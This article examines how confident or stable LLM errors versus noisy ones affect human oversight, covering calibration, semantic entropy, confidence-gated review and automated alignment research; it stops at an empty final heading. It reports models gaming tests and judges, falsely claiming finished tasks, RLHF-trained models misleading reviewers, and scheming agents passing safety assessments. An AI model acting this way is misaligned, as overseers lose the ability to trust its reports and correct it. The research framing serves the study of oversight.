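# Confidently wrong and uncertainly wrong AI outputs, and what each means for human oversight

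## What confidently wrong and uncertainly wrong mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes generate false text. Human oversight of AI consists largely of catching false outputs before anyone relies on them. People rarely have time to check everything, so they look for cues about which outputs to check more closely. Two common cues are how much confidence accompanies the output and whether the model gives the same output when asked again. Either cue, or both, can fail to reveal an error, and it is not obvious which kind of error does more damage.

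*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model Qwen3-8B gave the capital of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon. The capital is Regina; Saskatoon is the larger city. The model output only the name and assigned that text an average probability of 0.987. If it had instead replied, "I think it may be Saskatoon, but I am not certain," the claim would still be false, but the reader would have a reason to look it up. The first reply is a confident error and the second a hesitant error. Neither reply alone shows whether the model would answer Saskatoon if asked again.

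### Three measures of confidence

"Confidence" can mean at least three different measurements, and they need not agree.

Stated confidence is how sure a model's words make it sound. A model may give a number ("I am 80% sure") or hedge with phrases like "I think" and "possibly". An unhedged assertion also conveys confidence, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

Token probability comes from the way the model produces text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Call those probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, each one taking account of the question and of the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is their product:

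$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product for an answer with $n$ tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.41 and a geometric mean of about 0.74.

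Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about the token that matters. Suppose an eight-token sentence contains seven routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and one token that picks the city, with a probability of 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.88, even though the model gave the city less than a 50% chance. Some researchers therefore look only at the first token of a short answer, which usually determines the rest.

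Sample agreement can be measured without access to the model's internals. Someone asks the model the same question several times, groups the matching answers, and calculates the largest group's share of the total. If eight of ten attempts give Saskatoon, agreement is 80%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the measure is coarse because its precision depends on the number of samples. With five attempts at a yes-or-no question, agreement can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. The measure also assumes that answers resembling the model's other answers are more likely to be right, which Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call the consistency hypothesis in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*.

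The relevant measure of confidence depends on who is checking the output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence. An automated filter with access to the model can use token probabilities instead. The same answer may therefore count as confident for a human reader and uncertain for a filter, or the reverse, so anyone who calls an error "confident" has to say which measure they used.

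### Stability is a separate property

A stable error is a wrong answer that the same model repeats when someone asks again or rewords the question. A noisy error changes or disappears when the question is repeated or reworded. Answers vary because the software running a model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Developers can switch the randomness off so that the software always picks the most probable token. The model then almost always repeats its answer, even if that answer had a probability of only 0.35, so asking again with the randomness off reveals very little.

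Repeating a prompt and rewording it are also different tests, because rewording can expose an error that repetition misses. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the model Llama-3.1-8B. Given a plain prompt, the model answered all six times that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, which the researchers counted as correct. When they put an instruction to be truthful and accurate before the question, the model answered that it is the Arctic fox.

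Sample agreement measures how stable an answer is under repetition, but many methods use it as a measure of confidence. On that measure, a confident error that varies from one attempt to the next is close to a contradiction. Reading confidence from words or token probabilities separates it most clearly from stability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly distinguishes how decisive an assertion sounds from how often repeated answers contradict it. "1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" differ in decisiveness, but they do not conflict.

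All four combinations turn up in the literature, although one of them comes with a caveat:

- **Confident and stable.** The Saskatoon answer belongs to a class of errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When Huang and colleagues sampled such errors again, most came back unchanged.
- **Confident and noisy.** Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts brought 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each answer was confident in its wording, since it came without a hedge where silence was the instruction for not knowing.
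- **Hesitant and noisy.** Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does. Its answers ranged from regulating a growth pathway to regulating the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and token probabilities marked the answer as uncertain.
- **Hesitant and stable.** *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a question about how to bring on a sneeze, on which DeepSeek-V3.1 hedged with "not completely confident" yet made the same choice in sample after sample. That choice happened to be right. A wrong answer could take the same form, but the example shows only that hedged wording and a fixed answer can go together.

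| | Stable: the answer repeats | Noisy: the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "Saskatoon" and similar errors (token probability) | Three different birthdays, none hedged (stated) |
| **Hesitant** | The same hedged choice each time (stated; the documented answer was right) | Incompatible functions for one protein (token probability) |

The birthday case might well move to another row if we measured confidence by token probability. A date that the model picks almost at random probably had a low probability, even if the model stated it without hedging.

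A third property is whether an error is shared, meaning that several models, or a model and the person or system overseeing it, give the same wrong answer. An error can be stable within one model without being shared, if other models get the question right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Knowing that a model reports 90% confidence is useful only if the number means something. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

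$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In each bin $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the fraction that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the mean confidence. $N$ is the total number of answers.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. If it gets 45 of the first group right, its accuracy there is 75%, 15 percentage points below its confidence. If it gets 26 of the second group right, its accuracy there is 65%, 5 points above its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The ECE doesn't show that the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

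Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the toy calculation scores about 0.56, barely above chance, because its wrong answers split almost evenly between the two bins.

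A model can have either property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Conversely, a model could be right 60% of the time and report 99% confidence on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. Its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be about 0.39 if each confidence value had its own bin. An overseer who knew to review every answer below 97% would catch all of this model's errors, while one who trusted the reported confidence and reviewed only answers below 90% would catch none.

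Researchers differ on which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not show whether the confidence values themselves can be trusted. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well. Ranking seems the more basic requirement for deciding which outputs a person should read, because a reviewer can move a badly placed threshold after checking some answers, but no threshold helps if right and wrong answers have the same scores.

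Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of a thousand answers it gives at 95% confidence, about fifty will be wrong, and they will have the same confidence level as the correct ones.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers runs into a practical problem, which is that "Regina" and "It's Regina" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used on the STARD10 question, gets around this in three steps. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same (two answers belong together if each implies the other), and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

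$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in meaning-group $c$. Researchers can estimate it from token probabilities or, if those are unavailable, from the share of samples in each group. With shares and natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean Saskatoon give an entropy of 0, nine for Saskatoon and one for Regina give about 0.33, and a split of five, three and two among three cities gives about 1.03. Simhi and colleagues use the same name for a formula that does not weight the groups by their probability, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

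Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They distinguish these from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Consistent answers have low semantic entropy whether they are right or wrong.

### Bias, variance and the limits of voting

Statisticians have long called consistent error bias and arbitrary error variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the terms with a multiple-choice question, where bias is the tendency to pick one specific wrong option and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. The paper defines a model's error-incoherence as the fraction of its error that comes from variance, so 0 means that every error is consistent and 1 means that every error is inconsistent. This formal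 split matters mainly for tracking how errors change as models improve.

Suppose two models each get 80% of two-option questions right. The fixed model always gives the same answer to a given question, and that answer is wrong for a fifth of the questions. The random model has an 80% chance of being right each time someone asks it any of the questions. Anyone who reads one answer per question will find that both models are wrong about a fifth of the time.

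Now ask each question nine times and take the majority answer. The fixed model gives nine identical votes, so it stays at 80%. The random model goes wrong only if at least five of its nine votes are wrong, and its accuracy becomes

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{9-k} \approx 0.98$$

A reviewer can also use the votes to spot likely errors from the random model, but not from the fixed one. The random model still gets 2% of questions wrong, and more than four in five of those errors come from a five-to-four split. The fixed model's votes are unanimous whether its answer is right or wrong.

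None of this depends on stated confidence. Both models could attach "80% sure" to every answer, and both would be perfectly calibrated.

The random model is an idealization that assumes the nine attempts are independent and all questions are equally hard. If a real model has a 30% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, a majority vote over nine attempts lowers that chance to about 10%. Voting reduces random variation around the model's most likely answer, so it helps only when that answer is right.

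### The oversight methods

In a random spot-check, people review outputs chosen at random, whatever their confidence. If they read one output in ten, they see one error in ten on average, and they must still recognize it. In confidence-gated review, people read only the outputs whose confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 on token probability, nobody would review the Saskatoon answer, which had a probability of 0.987.

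Some checks use other models. A panel gives several models the same question or output and compares their verdicts. This may reveal one model's stable error if the others do not share it.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. These methods are meant for cases where a person may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct, even after reading all of it. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose flaws the judge would have missed alone, though protocols differ in how they allow for the judge's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opposing argument before deciding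 whether to accept it.

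## The case that stable, confident errors do more harm to oversight

People who take this view point out that overseers usually look more closely when an answer sounds unsure or changes when the question is repeated, and a stable, confident error does neither. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that people easily catch obvious hallucinations, and that the real trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, told the outlet that fewer hallucinations are no more comforting than hearing that most of an iceberg is under water.

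The full argument has four steps:

1. A confident error, by whichever measure the gate uses, passes confidence-gated review, so no person reads it.
2. A stable error comes back unchanged when someone asks again, so repetition does not expose it.
3. Reviewers take the repeated answer, or the same answer from several models, as corroboration.
4. Developers train models on human approval, which removes errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

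The worry is mainly about errors that are both confident and stable, because they escape both the confidence gate and repetition. If a confident error changes on a second attempt, repetition can still reveal it, and the gate can still catch a hesitant error that never changes.

### What a confidence gate leaves unread

Researchers worried about confident errors well before chatbots. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used the term "unknown unknowns" for cases that a predictive model labels wrongly with high confidence. They studied errors that come from systematic biases in the training data, and argued that because the model cannot detect such errors, finding them requires an oracle, meaning someone who can supply the right label.

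Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of which (2%) are wrong, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. Under a confidence gate, they read the 1,000 with the lowest token probability. Say 120 of the errors are among those 1,000, the other 80 are above the confidence threshold, and reviewers recognize every error they read.

| | Random spot-check of 1,000 | Confidence-gated review of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
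| Errors that reviewers find | 20 on average | 120 |
| Errors that remain | 180 on average | 80 |
| Chance that someone reads a given error above the threshold | 10% | 0% |

Defenders of this view can accept that reviewers find six times as many errors with the gate. They object that no one reads the remaining 80 and that the review gives no information about them. Reviewers would find the same 120 errors, and report the same 12% error rate in their pile, whether the accepted pile held 80 errors or 800.

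How much this matters depends on what share of a model's errors are confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that share for AI models that judge other models' outputs, counting an error as confident if the judge gave its label a probability of at least 0.9. When the share is low, a gate that accepts only confident labels can send most errors on for a second look. But the share can also be low because the judge is rarely confident, and then the gate accepts very few labels.

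Accepting a model's most confident answers and sending the rest to a reviewer can work well. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong, or 7.3%. The most confident 35% of its answers contained no errors. If the 80% of answers to which it gave the highest probability were accepted, a reviewer who read the other 243 would see 64 of the errors. The other 25, more than a quarter of the total, would go unread among the 975 accepted answers, an error rate of 2.6%.

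### Why repetition and agreement can mislead

When a gate misses confident errors, asking the model again catches those that vary between attempts. A second attempt would expose DeepSeek-V3's three unhedged birthdays, but not a stable error, which the model would repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing.

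A reviewer may find sixteen matching answers more convincing than one, which would be reasonable if the answers were independent. But samples from one model all come from the same training, including whatever produced the mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly argues that using consensus as a training signal can reinforce a wrong answer that was dominant from the start, because consensus contains no independent evidence of correctness. Agreement between different models is better evidence, but only to the extent that they make different errors.

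Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, tried a procedure that relies on confidence and agreement. Two models matched each garbled payment record to one of about 20 merchants, or answered that none fit. The procedure accepted a label when both models gave the same answer, after applying cut-offs to their stated confidence, and set the rest aside for review. Of 2,000 records, it accepted labels for 1,633 and set aside 367. Judged against expert labels, 51 of the accepted labels were wrong. In 46 of those cases, the procedure had recorded that no merchant fit when one did. Lowering the confidence cut-off to zero did not send any of the 46 to review.

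At least one of the two models was right on 358 of the 367 records set aside for human review. Reviewers would have spent most of their time on cases where a model had already proposed the right answer, while the errors the models shared were among the accepted labels. Huang, Pei and Wang therefore recommend sampling the accepted labels too. Agreement still improved accuracy. The accepted labels were 96.9% correct, about two percentage points better than either model alone with the same cut-offs, although the pair labeled fewer records.

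### What training on approval selects for

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. This discourages errors that the raters notice but not errors they miss, and it encourages errors that make the output look better.

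Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 28 errors remain and reviewers catch about 9 of them. Their catch rate falls from 74% to 33%, but the number of errors they miss also falls, from 26 to about 19. So removing the obvious errors does no harm by itself. It becomes harmful if reviewers relax because they see so few errors, or if training also produces new errors that are more convincing than the old ones.

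There is some reason to expect training on ratings to make errors more convincing. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but training can exploit a consistent bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes this argument about lenient AI judges, one of which gave four out of five to leaky interface code that a human expert rated two.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's outputs were and found that people preferred the more assertive outputs and that assertiveness distorted how people marked errors. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive was only preliminary. Raters may also favor answers that agree with them, a possibility that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) draws from earlier studies.

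*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines the effect in human reviewers. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Reviewers had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers accepted a much larger share of the wrong outputs. On the story questions, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

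These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories very short during training. In 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left, and the reward model did not see the story, so the model had little to learn except how to sound right. In the one setting they tested, they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward model.

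The original researchers replied, in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting texts short is common practice and that withholding the story imitates reviewers who have no time to read it. The critics did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It better supports the narrower claim that training on approval produces persuasive errors when neither the model nor the rater can determine the right answer. Even that is uncertain, because when the critics ran the newer model with the shortened stories, it stayed near chance accuracy without gaming the reward model.

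Studies of AI judges provide clearer evidence. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then pushed it towards answers like those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different developers also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern with separate judges that stay fixed during training.

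Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. Low accuracy allows a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy, because that gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was free to reason and started out about 84% accurate, the gap after training was only about nine percentage points. This evidence suggests that the danger is greatest when a model is working at the limit of its abilities.

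### Undetected errors in automated safety research

AI agents may soon work at that limit on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that handing more and more of this research to such agents could lead developers to release a dangerous system, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. The paper does not test this claim experimentally.

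Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps researchers decide whether the next generation is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the research failed to find a way of making the next agent safe, the researchers would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with an assessment that looks compelling but is wrong without anybody noticing.

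They think this could happen because alignment research involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, though some are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On the hard ones, human judgment is systematically flawed, so collecting more opinions may repeat the mistake. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Alignment research is prone to such mistakes because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the system's behavior after release.

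Human researchers make errors of this kind too. The paper gives five reasons why the errors of AI agents may be harder to find:

- Training optimizes the agents' work for human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not make and so might not look for. An agent could name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and give the test away to the model taking it.
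- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- A safety assessment may draw on far more research than people could produce, which makes hidden links between the results harder to spot. The volume also puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.
- Solutions for very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

The point about approval has some experimental support, with the reservations above, but the points about unfamiliar mistakes and incomprehensible arguments are largely predictions. The paper cites reports on two models from spring 2026 as early signs of trouble. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. According to the paper, though, people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

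A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. The paper imagines ten studies that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose there is an even chance at the outset that the agent is scheming. A safe agent passes every study, and a scheming agent passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass all ten. After ten passes the probability of scheming is

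$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 0.09$$

That is more than ninety times the first figure, even though every study reported its results correctly. An assessor who treated the studies as independent would be badly overconfident.

In most sciences, later work tends to expose a mistake like this. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies: training agents on tasks that are easier to check and relying on the skill to carry over, or using scalable oversight. They doubt that existing protocols, including debate, can combine correlated evidence properly.

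The argument is about errors that recur across the agents' work and that reviewers share or overlook. It applies even if no agent sounds sure of itself. Confidence becomes relevant at the end, when the assessment underestimates the probability of danger.

### How far random spot-checks help

The main objection to this case is that reviewers can compare a random sample of outputs with known answers, and this check doesn't depend on how confident or stable the errors are. An atlas shows that Saskatoon is not the capital of Saskatchewan, even if the model says it is every time and with high probability.

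If a fraction $e$ of outputs are wrong and a reviewer recognizes a fraction $r$ of the errors they read, the probability of finding at least one error in $n$ random checks is

$$1 - (1 - e\,r)^{n}$$

If 2% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer who recognizes every error has a $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one in 100 checks. If the reviewer recognizes only one error in five, the chance of finding an error falls to 0.4% per check and to $1 - 0.996^{100}$, or about 33%, over 100 checks. The reviewer would then need about 500 checks to have an 87% chance again.

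Extra checks do not correct the estimated error rate, though. After 10,000 checks, this reviewer would have found about 40 errors and would report a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate, with a small margin of error.

Weak recognition also affects whether a review is worth paying for. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let $q$ be the probability that an output is right, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review, and $r_H$ the probability that the output is still wrong after review. Review has the lower expected cost when

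$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

If an output has a 2% chance of being wrong, a perfect reviewer is worth paying for if an error costs more than 50 times as much as a review. If the reviewer recognizes only one error in five, the error rate after review, $r_H$, is 1.6%, and an error has to cost more than 250 times as much as a review.

Random selection ensures that reviewers read confident errors in proportion to how often they occur, and known answers ensure that reviewers recognize them. If reviewers in the earlier example checked 100 random outputs from the 9,000 that the gate accepted, known answers would give them a 59% chance of finding at least one of the 80 errors. Without known answers, if they recognized one in five of the errors they read, the chance would be 16%.

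Defenders of the view reply that known answers are missing where oversight matters most. This is true of some important work, but atlases, software tests and expert labels already cover a lot of ordinary AI output. Zhou used a hidden set of correct answers to find that a model accepting 94% of its own answers was right only 20% of the time. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that even in alignment research, much of the empirical work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

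Reviewers can also do without known answers if they can work out their own. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute each one before deciding, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. However, this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the same procedure made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is least useful when the judge is much less capable than the system it checks, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

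When nobody can work out the right answer to a task, it may help to test oversight methods on substitute tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, or finished research too recent for the model to have learned about. Such tests could measure how many errors reviewers recognize, a figure that had to be assumed in the calculations above. Someone would still have to judge whether the figure holds for the real task.

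The reply about missing answers also sets confident errors apart from hesitant ones less than it might seem to, because a reviewer without a known answer cannot correct either kind. Hesitation only warns the reviewer, which is useful if the reviewer can postpone the decision and the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

The reply is most convincing for the safety assessment itself. Spot-checks estimate how common errors are across many outputs, but releasing a new system is one decision based on one assessment. Reviewers could check each of the ten studies behind that assessment against known answers and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

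## The case that noisy errors do more harm to oversight

A stable error can go unnoticed for a long time, but once people find it, they know where to expect it. They can stop using the system for that kind of question, add a check, or ask the developers for a fix. People who think noisy errors do more harm argue that a flawed system is usable only if its users know its flaws. If it fails in unpredictable places, nobody can learn when to step in. If it fails on only some attempts at a task, a successful test is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. And if it is an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending payments or changing files, one bad attempt may do permanent damage.

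This argument is about where and how often errors occur, not how confidently they are stated. Noisy errors stated with low confidence at least give the reader a warning. The harder cases are noisy errors stated confidently, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for the same person.

### Learning where a system fails

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a game in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out defective objects on an assembly line, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers decided at random which kinds of objects were defective, so the workers weren't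 supposed to learn the task itself. They could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong, and they got feedback after every choice.

Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They varied how simple this boundary was. With a simple boundary, Marvin might be wrong about objects that were both red and square. With a more complex one, it was also wrong about objects that were both small and round. Workers earned more with the simple boundary. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave the workers more possible rules to consider.

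The researchers also varied how random the boundary was. In three conditions, Marvin made errors only on objects that fit a rule, and got 100%, 85% or 70% of those wrong. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%, although the added randomness made some workers slower to trust Marvin. In a fourth condition, Marvin got 85% of the objects that fit the rule wrong and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

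Some of that shortfall may have been unavoidable. Even a worker who knew the rule perfectly could have anticipated Marvin's success or failure on only 85% of objects, because the remaining cases followed no visible pattern. The payoffs may have mattered too. When Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting its advice earned an average of

$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent}$$

instead of 4, so workers had little to gain from trusting it even where it was fairly reliable. The experiment was also small. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam.

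These results are only indirectly about stability. Workers could learn when Marvin was wrong because its errors shared a visible feature, not because it would have repeated them. A model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, while the questions it gets wrong have nothing in common that a user can see. Bansal and colleagues note that this can happen when the system uses information the user doesn't have, so its failures look random to the user. Conversely, the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave changed from one attempt to the next, but a user could still learn not to trust it with the birthdays of little-known people.

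Even fixed patterns of error can be hard to learn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a user study from a program to make AI systems explain their behavior, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. People played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2 with an optional AI helper. The researchers had deliberately given the helper faults that appeared under fixed conditions. One made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. The helper did badly in about a third of the rounds.

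Druce and colleagues found no evidence that players understood the helper significantly better, or performed significantly better with it, before they received explanations of its actions. Afterwards they improved at both. Players often drew enemies out of the bottom left to prevent the fault. Some still held on to wrong ideas, though, and a few rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues suggest that a "simpler, more consistent, and less capable AI" may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one. They inferred this from the study and did not test two such systems against each other.

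Language models have some failure patterns that people could learn. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped questions by topic or skill and looked for groups in which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. On a set of school math problems, five such groups accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A user who knew about that group would still have no warning of most of GPT-4o's errors, unless grouping the questions differently revealed more patterns.

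Teaching people these patterns made them better at predicting when a model would fail, but it did not make their answers more accurate when they used the model's help. One possible reason is that a person may know not to trust the model on a problem and still be unable to solve it.

### Safeguards designed for human mistakes

Institutions have had a long time to learn how people fail. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists some of the safeguards they have developed: casinos rotate dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it, and accountants enter every transaction twice. These safeguards work because human mistakes have patterns. People tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know, and more often when tired or distracted. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, and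 will often admit to not knowing calculus.

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes lack these patterns. The errors seem to occur at random times and on any topic, so a model that handles a difficult business question may then get something wrong that a child would know. They conclude that developers should either make AI mistakes more like human ones or invent new safeguards.

The strong version of this claim does not fit the evidence from Stringham and colleagues, who found that some errors cluster by topic. Schneier and Sanders also complain that a model states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. People who worry most about stable, confident errors make the same complaint. If errors were scattered across topics but came with low confidence, a confidence gate could catch them on any topic. One remedy Schneier and Sanders propose, asking the same question repeatedly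 in slightly different ways and combining the answers, works better on noisy errors than on stable ones.

It is also unclear how much the strangeness of AI mistakes bothers users. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex, but this difference was not statistically significant.

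Both groups saw errors with a fairly clear pattern, so the experiment does not show how people respond to errors without one. Few studies have compared patterned errors with unpatterned ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little earlier research compares different patterns of AI errors.

### Finding and repairing a fault

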